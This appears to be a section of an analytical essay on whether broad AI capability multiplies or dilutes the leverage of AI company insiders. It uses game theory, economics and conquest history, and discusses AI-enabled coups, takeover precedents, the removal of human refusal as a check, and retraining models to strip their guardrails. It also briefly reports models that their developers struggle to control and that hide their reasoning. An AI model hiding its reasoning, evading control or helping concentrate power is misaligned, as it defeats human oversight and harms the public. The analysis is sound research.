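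The insider may also be able to find out where the lead is widest before choosing an arena. If leads follow a bell curve across arenas, the largest of five independent leads is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the average lead. If the leads instead have a correlation of 0.7, about what researchers find between AI benchmarks in different subjects, that advantage falls to 0.64 standard deviations.

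Being free to choose an arena is worth less if some successes are more valuable than others. An insider may be furthest ahead in an arena where winning changes little, as with Anthropic's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but the calculation gives every win equal weight.

### Guarding every front

An opponent who doesn't know which arena the insider will choose may have to defend all of them. Game theorists study this problem with the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel proposed in 1921. Two players simultaneously divide limited resources among several battlefields. Whoever commits more to a battlefield wins it, and each player tries to win as many as possible.

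The defender's position is worse if the attacker needs to win only one battlefield. Suppose the defender has 100 units, the attacker has 51 and puts them all on one battlefield chosen at random, and ties go to the defender. If there is only one battlefield, the attacker always loses. If there are five, the defender can match the attacker's 51 units on at most one of them, so the attacker wins at least 80% of the time.

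| Attacker's units | Battlefields out of five that a defender with 100 units can hold | Attacker's minimum chance of breaking through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0% |
| 21 | 4 | 20% |
| 26 | 3 | 40% |
| 34 | 2 | 60% |
| 51 | 1 | 80% |

Moving the defenses around doesn't help, because some battlefields are always too weak.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, studied a related contest in which the defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. If there are enough fronts, the defender gains nothing, even with an advantage on each of them. When both sides play as well as they can, the defender sometimes surrenders without making any effort.

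Opening more fronts helps only some players. *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010) models a Blotto game in which players can add battlefields before the contest begins. The stronger player never adds any, but the weaker player does when the gap in resources is large enough, because this spreads the stronger player's forces thinly. On this reasoning, breadth should help an AI company most against a much stronger opponent, such as a government. A company that was already the strongest in its industry would prefer to keep the contest narrow.

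People who play the game in laboratories behave much as the theory predicts. In *An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (2009), when the larger commitment always won a battlefield, weaker players unpredictably left some battlefields empty and concentrated on the rest, while stronger players put something on every battlefield. When a larger commitment only improved the odds of winning, both sides spread their resources. The advantage of concentrating therefore depends on how reliably the larger commitment wins, and it should be smaller in areas such as finance and persuasion, where chance plays a larger part.

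Information can also make up for a lack of resources. *Characterizing the interplay between information and strength in Blotto games* (2019) identified conditions under which the better-informed player has the advantage despite having fewer resources. It also considered a weaker player who can trade some of its resources for information. A model that is good at research might help an insider in the same way, by showing which fronts are worth contesting.

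The Blotto game has a single defender with a single budget, which describes most societies poorly. Trading firms defend their profits, network engineers defend their networks, and political parties defend their votes. An AI company that enters all three arenas doesn't make any of these opponents divide its resources. A national government is closer to the defender in the game, but its agencies have separate staffs. An attack on several fronts might instead stretch the attention of the few people at the top.

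The game also leaves out retaliation. If a company threatens a government on five fronts, the government doesn't have to win on all five, because it can cut off the company's power supply or arrest its executives. The defender's problem is serious only if the attacker is hard to identify or punish.

### When every stage has to go well

The space shuttle *Challenger*, which had thousands of components, exploded in 1986 because cold weather made its O-rings, a type of rubber seal, malfunction. The economist Michael Kremer named a model of production after these seals in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). The model describes work made up of several tasks, where a mistake in any one can ruin the product. For example, a company with an excellent product, factory and accounting department can still fail because of bad marketing.

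Kremer gave each worker a quality q, the share of the product's full value that remains, on average, after that worker's task. A q of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise destroys the product, or someone who always reduces its value by 5%. Expected output is

y = kᵅ × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ) × nB,

where n is the number of tasks, k is capital, α measures how strongly output responds to capital, and B is output per worker with one unit of capital if nobody makes a mistake. If capital and the number of tasks stay the same, only the product of the qualities matters.

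In a job with five stages whose effects multiply, a 10% gain in one stage raises output by 10%, while a 10% gain in all five raises it by 61% (1.1⁵ = 1.61). Five gains of 10% would add up to 50%, so only 11 of the 61 percentage points come from multiplication. The effect is much stronger for large gains. Doubling quality in one stage doubles output, and doubling it in all five multiplies output by 32.

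The same arithmetic shows why one excellent secret can be worth little. Someone who does one stage perfectly and the other four at 50% gets 0.5⁴, or about 6%, of the full value, while someone who does all five at 90% gets 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The Soviet researchers whose magnetron apparently never reached a radar set were in roughly the first position. A broad AI system could put its holder in the second position even if the system weren't the best in the world at anything.

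But no stage's q can exceed 1. An established firm that does every stage at 95% already gets 77% of the full value, so a perfect AI would add only 29% to its output. Such firms are common in Kremer's model because the best workers end up together. A firm with good people in most of its tasks loses the most from a poor worker in the last one, so it bids the most for a good worker. For an AI company entering a new arena, breadth may therefore be mainly a quick way to catch up with rivals that spent decades hiring good people.

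Kremer also assumed that quantity can't replace quality within a single chain of tasks, so two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one. This assumption is doubtful for AI in stages where a computer can reliably check the answer, because an insider can get better results there by paying for more attempts. In stages that require judgment, such as deciding whether to trust a business partner, the insider has no such check, so the assumption still applies.

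A more damaging weakness of the O-ring argument is that the stages multiply, so doing one badly can cancel the gains from the others. If AI improves four stages by 10% each but the insider does the fifth a third worse than the people who used to do it, output is 1.1⁴ × 2/3, or about 98% of what it was before. This could easily happen to a physicist's firm that has brilliant AI engineers but deals clumsily with regulators.

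In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb describe an effect that partly makes up for this. They assume that a worker has a fixed amount of time and that machines can take over some tasks at a given quality, so the worker can spend more time on the rest. Someone with ten hours for five equal tasks could spend two hours on each, or all ten on one task if machines did the other four. Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes the return from automating others, so automating several together may be worthwhile even when automating any one alone would not be. This is an argument for breadth, because an AI that could do only one of the tasks might not be worth using at all.

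Kremer's workers make mistakes independently, but copies of one AI model probably don't. Correlated failures hurt the insider in the choice of arena, but they help here. If five stages each succeed 90% of the time, all five succeed 59% of the time when mistakes are independent and 90% of the time when they always coincide. The drawback is that one copy may fail to notice another's mistake. Kremer discusses work in which later workers can catch earlier errors, and gives Rembrandt's studio as an example. One assistant prepared the canvas, another painted most of the figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if the rest was acceptable. If he had shared his assistants' blind spots, he would have wasted more time finishing flawed paintings.

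### Fewer people who can refuse or talk

Someone who has a secret technology in one domain and wants to use it in a larger plan has to recruit specialists in other domains. Decrypted messages had no effect on a battle until a commander acted on them, and a rich trader who wants political influence has to hire people who understand campaigns. Any of these specialists may refuse to help or tell someone about the plan.

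Suppose a plan needs four specialists, and each has a 90% chance of staying silent, independently of the others. The chance that all four stay silent is 0.9⁴, or 66%. If each also has a 20% chance of refusing to take part, the chance that all four join and stay silent is (0.8 × 0.9)⁴, or 27%. A narrow AI system that replaces one specialist still leaves three people who might talk, so it raises the chance of silence only from 66% to 73%. A system broad enough to do all four jobs leaves only whatever risk the AI itself brings.

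The 90% figure can't apply to every secret. If it did, the chance of 100 people all keeping quiet would be about 1 in 38,000, yet thousands of people at Bletchley Park kept Ultra secret for decades. They believed in their work, and the law would have punished them for talking. People are presumably much more likely to speak up about a plan they think is wrong, so the need for collaborators is a stronger check on illegitimate plans than on legitimate ones.

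The Forethought report on AI-enabled coups points out that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. It calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, and is largely about what would happen if that check disappeared. AI that could do all the work of soldiers, civil servants and other workers would remove it. Weapons research would no longer need engineers who might expose it, and strikes would lose much of their force. A new ruler could later replace even the supporters who had helped him into office.

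In his AXRP interview, Davidson explained why coups depend so heavily on other people. He cited Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers mainly want to be on the winning side and avoid bloodshed, so each soldier's choice depends on what he expects the others to do. Widespread dissatisfaction can also undo a coup after it succeeds, as Davidson said happened to a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one. In the United States, he said, soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too. He argued that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation a government now needs.

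One reply is that the models may refuse to help. The Forethought report predicts that AI systems will not be slavishly loyal to their leaders by default, and that developers will face pressure to make them follow laws and ethical norms. But whether the models refuse depends on which norms they follow. In one of the report's scenarios, managers persuade a company that ethical limits would hurt productivity, so the AI systems it uses as engineers refuse only illegal instructions and carry out unethical ones that later make a coup possible.

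Copies of one model are also more likely than separate people to all make the same decision about whether to go along with a plan. If four human specialists each have an independent 90% chance of going along, the chance that all four do so is 66%. For four copies of a model with the same 90% chance, it is close to 90%. If the model does refuse, the whole workforce refuses, and nobody can win it over one member at a time with money or threats. An executive might instead have the model retrained, or use a version without the usual restrictions. Forethought reported in 2025 that company employees already had access to "helpful-only" models with few safety guardrails.

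Retraining, however, still takes people. In 2025 the Forethought researchers thought it would be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because it required a lot of technical work. They expected it to become much easier once AI could do that work. Since then, AI companies have automated more of their research, but not all of it. Executives also can't count on a model they don't fully control to obey them, and insiders at both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported trouble controlling their companies' strongest models.

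The other reply is that AI can replace an insider's helpers more easily than the people the insider has to deal with. A model can draft a contract or a legal argument, but another company still has to sign the contract and a judge still decides the case. An insider with a million AI workers needs the consent of banks, voters, suppliers and regulators as much as anyone else does. Davidson's answer depends on AI and robots that can take over the work of a whole society, including its army, and no such robots exist.

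Breadth most plausibly multiplies an insider's leverage in work that needs few outsiders. A small team with thousands of AI agents can now carry out a large research project that once required hundreds of people, and fewer people will know about it. The team will usually still need someone else's agreement to use the results.

### When one gain pays for the next

Gains in one domain can sometimes fund or inform an attempt in another. Trading profits can buy computing power, and better software can speed up chip design. If this happens several times in a row, a group could become much stronger than its first advantage would suggest.

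Suppose a group with a strength of 1 can beat any rival up to twice as strong as itself, and that it takes over the whole strength of each rival it beats. It beats a rival with a strength of 2 and now has 3. It can then beat one with 6, which brings it to 9, and go on to beat one with 18 and one with 54, which brings it to 81, even though the last rival could have crushed it at the start.

The result depends on how much of each gain carries over, which is again the problem of fungibility. If the group keeps only a tenth of what each rival had, four victories of this kind bring it from 1 to about 2.1. It also has to win every time, because a group that loses once may lose everything. If each victory has an 80% chance, the chance of winning four in a row is 41%.

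Rivals can also prevent the later victories by acting early. In the example, the rival with a strength of 54 waits while the group grows from 1 to 27. A real rival would probably attack sooner or join forces with the others. Chaining therefore works best when the early gains are hidden or when the rivals distrust one another more than they fear the group.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo responded to the idea that an AI could take over the world only if it were stronger than everyone else combined. He argued that in three early 16th-century conquests, very small forces took huge regions with advantages that were real but not overwhelming.

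| | Hernán Cortés | Francisco Pizarro | Afonso de Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1519 | 1532 | 1506 |
| Target | Aztec empire | Inca empire | Key ports around the Indian Ocean |
| European soldiers | About 500 at first | 168 | Usually about 1,000 |
| Main technical advantages | Steel, horses, guns | Steel, horses, guns | Somewhat better ships, armor and cannons |
| Epidemic | Smallpox, during the war | Already under way | None that mattered |
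| Result | Capital fell in 1521 | Spanish control complete by 1572 | Plan largely achieved by 1513 |

Cortés's campaign looks most like a chain. He gained allies on his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000 people. He then ruled it indirectly for a time by holding the emperor hostage. When the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his own to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and added the survivors to his army. The Aztecs drove him out of the city in the summer of 1520 with heavy losses. He recovered in Tlaxcala, a state hostile to the Aztecs, and returned in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies.

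Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains these victories. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left, even though they knew the country far better than he did. He guesses that the conquerors also had an advantage in strategy and diplomacy, which came from experience. The Portuguese, for example, had been seizing ports and building forts along the African coast for more than a century. On this account, each conqueror combined several moderate advantages, as an AI insider might.

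In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. He also played down the Spaniards' equipment. Their guns took two minutes to reload, and many soldiers swapped their metal armor for Aztec cloth armor, which was more comfortable and almost as good.

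Historians give the allies a much larger role. The archaeologist David Carballo writes in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without them. The people of Tlaxcala had resisted the Aztecs for decades before Cortés arrived, and they fought him too before joining him. They then provided tens of thousands of experienced warriors, as well as food, shelter and knowledge of the country. In the final assault, at most about one in 80 fighters on Cortés's side was Spanish, by Kokotajlo's own figures.

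This makes it less clear whose chain it was. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Restall writes that native people saw the war as their own civil war, in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary role. The Tlaxcaltecs could have said that they used a small foreign force with good steel to destroy an old enemy. But they misjudged what would follow. Carballo explains that states in the region usually taxed those they defeated and left them to govern themselves, while Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Tlaxcala still negotiated some autonomy and kept it for the rest of the century.

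Unlike historians who play down technology, Camilla Townsend makes it central to her account of the Spanish conquest of Mexico in *Burying the White Gods* (2003). She includes ships, navigation tools, horses and printing presses as well as steel and guns. She argues that the Mexicans recognized the gap immediately and responded to it intelligently. Her account supports the idea that breadth matters, because the Spanish advantage lay in many technologies that worked together. Guns were slow to load, for example, and the Spanish also needed ships and navigation tools to get an army across the Atlantic.

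Disease is the most serious objection to using Mexico as evidence. According to lecture notes from the University of Warwick, at least one person in the force that Cortés brought back to Tenochtitlan in 1520 had smallpox. An epidemic then struck the city before the siege and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. The Europeans had some immunity, which the Aztecs lacked. This gave Cortés an enormous advantage that he had neither planned nor understood, and having a better AI model provides nothing similar.

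Kokotajlo at first accepted part of this criticism and limited his claim to times of chaos and disruption, but he dropped that limit after reading three histories. He argued in an online reply that smallpox also struck Cortés's native allies, and that Tenochtitlan still had enough defenders to fight hard. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the allies would have beaten a healthy city under its chosen leader. ICT reports that Restall attributes the Aztec defeat to a combination of contagious disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

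Afonso is therefore the more useful test, since his success owed nothing to disease. His opponents had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. But the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* that Europeans gained control of the sea largely by default, because the great Asian powers cared mostly about land. In *Myths of military revolution*, he attributes early European expansion to local allies and, above all, to the Europeans' deference to powerful states. Portuguese ships and guns plainly mattered in battle, so "by default" may be too strong. Still, Afonso wanted ports, not empires, and he did best at sea, which his strongest potential opponents had largely neglected. His case may be better evidence for the value of choosing where to compete than for chaining.

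The three successes are also a small sample, and all of them are famous. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking them, arguing that three such conquerors are unlikely to have come from one small region within a few decades by coincidence. But he said at his talk that perhaps half a dozen to a dozen other expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Cortés and Pizarro nearly did the same, and the Aztecs came close to wiping out Cortés's men more than once.

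The conquests count against the idea that breadth reduces the need for other people. Cortés's several advantages let him recruit more followers, and without those followers he could not have tried again after his defeat in 1520. An AI workforce might save an insider from having to find allies, but it would not weaken the opponent the way the Tlaxcaltecs weakened the Aztecs, by turning neighboring peoples against them.

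The conquerors also did not always keep the power they had won. Afonso had carried out most of his plan within seven years, but his rivals at home then had him demoted.

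## How could breadth dilute an insider's leverage?

The inventors of widely useful technologies have also had trouble keeping what they gained, because most of the value arises in other people's businesses and the inventor has to share it. An AI company could have the same problem. Its insiders also have to divide their computing power and attention among the fields they enter, while the owner of a single good secret has fewer such choices.

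### Why the owners of broad technologies capture so little

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in *General Purpose Technologies: "Engines of Growth"?* (1995). An electric motor, for example, is worth little until a manufacturer builds a washing machine around it or rearranges a factory to take advantage of it. Those uses give the motor's maker a reason to improve it, and a better motor encourages more uses.

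The maker of a general-purpose technology, such as the electric motor, and its users decide separately, and each ignores part of the benefit to the others. A factory owner who buys motors early helps pay for improvements that later buyers will enjoy, but nobody rewards her for it. The maker receives only some of what an improvement is worth to its customers. If it kept the motor to itself, it would also have to build the washing machines and factories that use it. Owners of such technologies therefore usually sell or license them.

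The economist David Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, gives four reasons why owners of general-purpose technologies capture only a tiny fraction of the value. One is that a single company can't control all the complementary inputs. In 1959, the British glassmaker Pilkington introduced the float process for making flat glass. By 1974 the process had cut production costs by about 75%, and Pilkington had strong patents on it. But the family-owned firm couldn't build plants all over the world, so it licensed the process to other manufacturers for 6% of their revenue. If a manufacturer's costs on $100 of sales fell from $80 to $20, it would have paid Pilkington $6 of the $60 it saved.

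Another reason is that nobody knows at first what the technology will be worth. When the laser was invented around 1960, it had no obvious application. The owner also usually sells only a component of the finished product, which makes it hard to charge each customer what the component is worth to them. If a patented technology makes a phone worth $100 more to the average buyer, the patent's owner will get much less than $100, because the phone maker needs a share and the owner has to pay to sue copiers. Finally, the owner is in a weak position to bargain if customers know that it couldn't enter their industry itself. Teece concludes that the more industries can use a technology, the smaller the share of its value the owner is likely to keep. *Profiting from Enabling Technologies?* also treats technologies with uses in many domains as a separate problem from those with only a few.

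An AI company is in a better position than Pilkington in some ways. It rents access to its model without handing over the model, so it can raise the price, refuse certain requests or cut a customer off. Its threat to enter a customer's industry is also more believable if the model can do much of the work. Both advantages depend on customers having no other supplier nearly as good. If the company sells access, however, its customers get most of the benefit, and the insiders no longer have exclusive access. If it keeps the model to itself, it has to find the complementary inputs for every arena it wants to enter.

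Teece mentions one way around this problem. Eli Whitney patented the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibers from seeds, in 1794, and lost his profits in lawsuits over the patent. The economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1971 that Whitney could have foreseen that his machine would make cotton cheaper and land more expensive, and could have bet on both changes. An inventor who does this needs money and a market but no factories. Breadth helps because a technology with many uses affects many prices. An AI insider who tries this has to obey insider trading laws. Such bets can also go badly when other traders discover them, as happened to the investment fund Situational Awareness.

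### Bell Labs and the transistor

The transistor is a small device that switches or amplifies electric current. Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, made the first working one in 1947. The vacuum tubes that did this job before were larger and often burned out. AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, had revenues equal to 1.9% of US GDP in 1950, so few companies have been better placed to exploit an invention.

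Bell instead licensed its transistor patents to other companies on standard terms from 1952 (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021, *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*). More than 30 companies each paid $25,000 in advance. Thirty payments come to $750,000, or about 0.014% of the Bell System's annual revenue of $5.3 billion. In 1953, Bell cut its royalty from 5% of a transistor's selling price to 2%. It also held a nine-day meeting where it taught more than 100 people from almost 40 licensees how to make the device.

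Bell had two motives. The US government had sued it in 1949 for monopolizing telephone equipment, and its managers didn't want to draw attention to their market power by charging high prices. Its engineers also hoped to learn from other companies' improvements, the sort of benefit Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's theory would predict.

Other companies benefited from the offer. Sony, then a struggling young firm, took a license in 1953 and by 1957 was making a pocket radio that sold more than 1.5 million units. To measure the wider effect, Nagler and colleagues counted how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's transistor patents, and compared this with citations to similar patents held by other firms. Licensing raised citations by about 135% of the comparison group's average, and many of the additional citations came from other fields of technology. No patent is really comparable with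 the transistor's, but a second method gave a similar result. It compared citations to Bell's patents from fields close to telephony with citations from fields far from it.

The government's lawsuit ended in 1956 with a settlement that made Bell license all its existing patents for free and kept it out of every industry except telecommunications. *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) studied the 7,820 affected patents, 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. In the first five years, other companies' inventions based on these patents increased by 17%. For the transistor, however, Nagler and colleagues found no further increase after the royalty fell to zero, so access mattered more than price.

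Almost all of the increase after 1956 was outside telecommunications. Anyone could now use Bell's patents to make a better telephone, but Bell's local telephone companies connected only those made by Bell's manufacturing subsidiary. Bell kept its monopoly until another lawsuit broke it up in 1984. Bell's leverage over telephone users and rival manufacturers came from the network, a complementary input, and hardly depended on exclusive rights to its inventions.

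Because of the lawsuit, we can't tell from this case how much Bell could have earned from the transistor if the government had left the company alone. It might have charged much more, or tried to make radios and computers itself. But the settlement suggests another limit on breadth. A government that objects to a company's power in one market can bar it from others, even those where the company has done nothing wrong.

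### Adoption and being first

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a similar argument about countries in his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He attributes Britain's success to the spread of machinery through many industries. Many scholars thought instead that a country rises by dominating new industries, such as cotton textiles in the 18th century. But textiles accounted for only a small part of Britain's later growth in productivity, according to *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Wellisz's (2024) review of the book.

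In The New Bazaar interview *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding said that France produced many of the major breakthroughs of the Industrial Revolution, but Britain had more people who understood applied mechanics. In the late 19th century the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates, yet it pulled ahead by training more mechanical engineers. He thinks the engineers mattered because using a new technology well takes a lot of reorganization. The first factories to adopt electricity replaced the central steam engine with an electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. Productivity rose only after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory.

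In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) tested the theory on armed forces. They predicted that electricity would affect warfare slowly and through many uses, and that it would favor countries with a strong civilian electrical industry. Other scholars expected such technologies to spread quickly and reduce the differences between armies. To separate the effect of breadth from other causes, Ding and Dafoe compared electricity with the submarine, a narrow technology from the same period, in Britain and Russia.

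Russia had some early successes with electricity. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it jammed the radios of Japanese warships. The Russian military trained scientists and subsidized manufacturers. But Russia had no leading electrical companies and relied on imported parts, which the First World War cut off. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones. The Russians lacked the equipment and skill to encrypt their messages, so the Germans could learn their marching orders. The Germans captured 100,000 men. Britain, with a much stronger electrical industry, had effective military radio and electrical systems for aiming naval guns.

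Russia did much better with submarines, which needed a smaller group of specialists. It had 18 diesel-electric submarines before the war and launched the first one that could lay mines. In the Baltic, one class of Russian submarines sank eight merchant ships in 1916–17, while British submarines sank 15 there over the whole war. If general poverty or a conservative officer corps had held back Russia's use of electricity, it should have held back its submarines too.

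The evidence fits the prediction, but it comes from two countries and two technologies, and Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case. The ship counts are also a weak measure, because Britain had only a small flotilla in the Baltic.

The theory applies less well to a company or a person. A country that wants to benefit from electricity has to bring it to thousands of factories and military units, but a company can focus on a few uses. Slow adoption by others may even help insiders, because an AI company that has already reorganized its work around its model stays ahead for longer if its competitors need years to do the same. A country could also adopt AI everywhere, as Ding recommends, while a few people control the model everyone uses.

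Ding's argument counts more against an insider who wants power over a whole society. A small company with an excellent model resembles the Russian mine specialists, who excelled at a few things but whose country lacked the industry to extend them. Unlike electricity, AI might do much of the engineers' work itself. In the interview, Ding said it was reasonable to suggest that AI might be different because it can help with its own development. But he thought people would still have to monitor the systems and reorganize their work, so he expected adoption to take decades. *Engines of power* suggests that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if it follows electricity's timetable.

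### Dividing a budget

An insider who competes in several arenas has to divide their computing power among them. Suppose the advantage in an arena equals the square root of the computing power used there, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. An insider with 100 units can then have an advantage of 10 in one arena or about 4.5 in each of five. A specialist who uses 25 units in just one of those five has an advantage of 5 and wins there.

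Five such specialists would defeat the insider in every domain without having to cooperate, even though each has only a quarter of the insider's budget. The square root doesn't affect who wins, because if both sides have equally good models, 25 units of computing power beat 20 under any rule by which more computing power brings a greater advantage.

But the insider is supposed to have a better model. The last column of the table assumes that this model gives 20% more advantage for the same computing power.

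| Arenas entered | Units in each arena | Insider's advantage, same model as specialist | Insider's advantage, model 20% better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 50 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 3 | 33 | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 25 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

With the same model as the specialists, the insider can win in three arenas or tie in four. A model only 12% better is enough to win in all five. But specialists may have their own advantages, such as the expert judgments behind Bridgewater's model for financial reading, and could then win with far fewer than 25 units.

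Spreading the budget across five arenas gives the insider an advantage of about 4.5 in each, or about 22 in total, more than twice the 10 available in a single arena. The insider should therefore spread its budget if every bit of advantage brings some reward, as it might in selling software. If only the winner is rewarded, as in an election, the insider should enter no more arenas than it can win.

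An insider doesn't have to enter all five arenas at once. It can put its whole budget into the most promising one and keep the option of moving later. This adds little expense for a company that sells a general model, because it has already paid for the model's breadth and can quickly switch its computers between tasks. Its staff, licenses and business relationships are harder to switch. If it waits until an arena looks promising before hiring traders or negotiating with a chip factory, it may be too late, but preparing for every arena in advance would use up much of its budget. Any computers it uses for its own plans also can't serve paying customers.

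### The slowest part of the job

Computing power helps only with the parts of a project that AI can do. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the underlying argument in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a project that lasts ten months, of which six are research that AI can speed up tenfold and four are spent waiting for permits and building a prototype. The research now takes 0.6 months, but the project still takes 4.6 months, so it is only about 2.2 times as fast.

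| Share of the work AI can speed up | Whole project, if AI is 10 times as fast | Whole project, if AI takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times as fast | 1.25 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

The same model could therefore make an insider nine times as fast at breaking into test computers but hardly any faster at getting a factory approved. Slow steps also reduce a better model's lead over a worse one. If a rival's model speeds up the research only fivefold, the rival finishes the ten-month project in 5.2 months. The insider's research goes twice as fast as the rival's, but the insider finishes only about 18 days earlier.

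Amdahl assumed that the job stays the same size. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with faster machines usually take on bigger problems. A team that keeps to the original ten months could do ten times as much research in the six months available for it. The extra research helps a great deal if the team is looking for software flaws, because each additional search may find another. It helps less with a merger, because ten times as many reports won't make the other company sign.

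The Stanford economist Charles Jones and his colleagues apply the same idea to the whole economy. They call the slowest tasks "weak links", an idea related to the O-ring model. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, combine tasks using a standard formula. For an economy in which AI performs tasks with a weight of a, and multiplies the output of those tasks by x while the rest stay the same, a simplified version is

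Y = (a·x^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − a)^(σ/(σ−1)),

where Y is total output relative to before. The number σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Below 1, every task is essential, and even unlimited output of some tasks leaves the total finite. When σ is exactly one half, the formula becomes Amdahl's law.

The result depends heavily on σ. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) describes one of Jones's illustrative calculations, in which output would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. The formula gives the same 19% for unlimited output of half the tasks if σ is 0.2, but output doubles if σ is 0.5.

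Jones and Tonetti's work suggests that breadth is valuable. They estimated that if US businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines for tasks already automated, about 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. A machine that keeps getting better at the same few tasks soon adds little, so a general AI that takes over many tasks should bring more growth than a narrow one. But the tasks not yet automated still limit total output. Even when Jones and Tonetti assumed that the whole economy would behave like the fast-moving computer industry, growth exploded only around 2060, when machines took over the last of those tasks.

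Several critics think the growth Jones and Tonetti project is too slow. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that companies will aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest, and that AI systems could act as additional workers. The blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts annual growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario.

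Even if Jones and Tonetti are right, a few insiders could gain a lot of leverage over their rivals while the economy grows slowly, because leverage depends on what others can do in return.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) also points out that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up its risks. A company building something needs every link to work, but an attacker has to break only one. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming skill to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Bottlenecks therefore limit an insider who wants to run an industry much more than one who threatens to disrupt it. An insider threatening disruption needs a lead only in cyber operations, so this danger comes more from depth in one arena than from breadth. Making such a threat also invites retaliation.

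### Too many decisions

Human attention is a weak link in every arena at once. AI agents can prepare trades, contracts and designs around the clock, but a person has to decide which of them to use. Jones notes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to choose which matrix to invert.

If a chief executive can properly review 40 important decisions a week and each arena produces 12, she can manage three arenas. Five arenas would produce 60 decisions a week, and after ten weeks she would have a backlog of 200, or five weeks' work. A more capable model might lengthen the backlog by producing good proposals faster. A specialist who has spent 20 years in one of these arenas needs less time for each decision and is more likely to notice a bad one.

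The executive can delegate to people or to the model. Delegating to people means relying on more colleagues who could refuse to take part or reveal her plans, so she loses some of the independence that made breadth attractive. Delegating to the model avoids this and works well where a computer can check the results. It is riskier in a negotiation or a political campaign, especially since insiders at both OpenAI and Anthropic say that some of their strongest models have hidden their reasoning. As models become more trustworthy, her limited attention should constrain her less, but she will have less control over what they do in her name.

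### Being noticed

Every arena has watchers looking for unusual behavior, such as stock exchanges, network defenders, journalists and competitors. If the watchers in each of five arenas independently have a 10% chance of noticing what an insider is doing, the chance that at least one group notices is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. One discovery may also expose the rest, because investigators could then look for the same model's work elsewhere. Similarly, careless use of Ultra in one theater of war could have exposed Britain's secret in all of them.

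This calculation assumes that the watchers in an arena are as likely to notice a small operation as a large one. If the chance of discovery instead depends only on the total amount of activity, five operations of 20 units are no more likely to be noticed than one of 100. The large one might even set off an alarm that the small ones wouldn't. Watchers in different arenas also tend not to share information. A financial regulator might see a slightly unusual trader and an election official a slightly unusual campaign, without either learning that the same company was behind both.

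Secrecy matters less to a company that does everything openly and legally, but such a company has to worry about how others react. An insider who stays in one field gives fewer people a reason to object than a company that enters many. Traders, software firms and politicians who normally have little in common might all support restrictions on a company that threatened each of them.

### What AI can supply for itself

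The obstacles may be smaller for AI than they were for electricity. Electricity couldn't redesign factories or train electricians. Before the First World War, the US Army struggled to keep the electricians it needed because an electrician-sergeant earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills could earn about $100. AI can write the software that connects it to a company's systems, teach employees to use it and do a growing share of the engineering. It has already helped OpenAI design a chip. AI might also earn money for an insider who lacks it.

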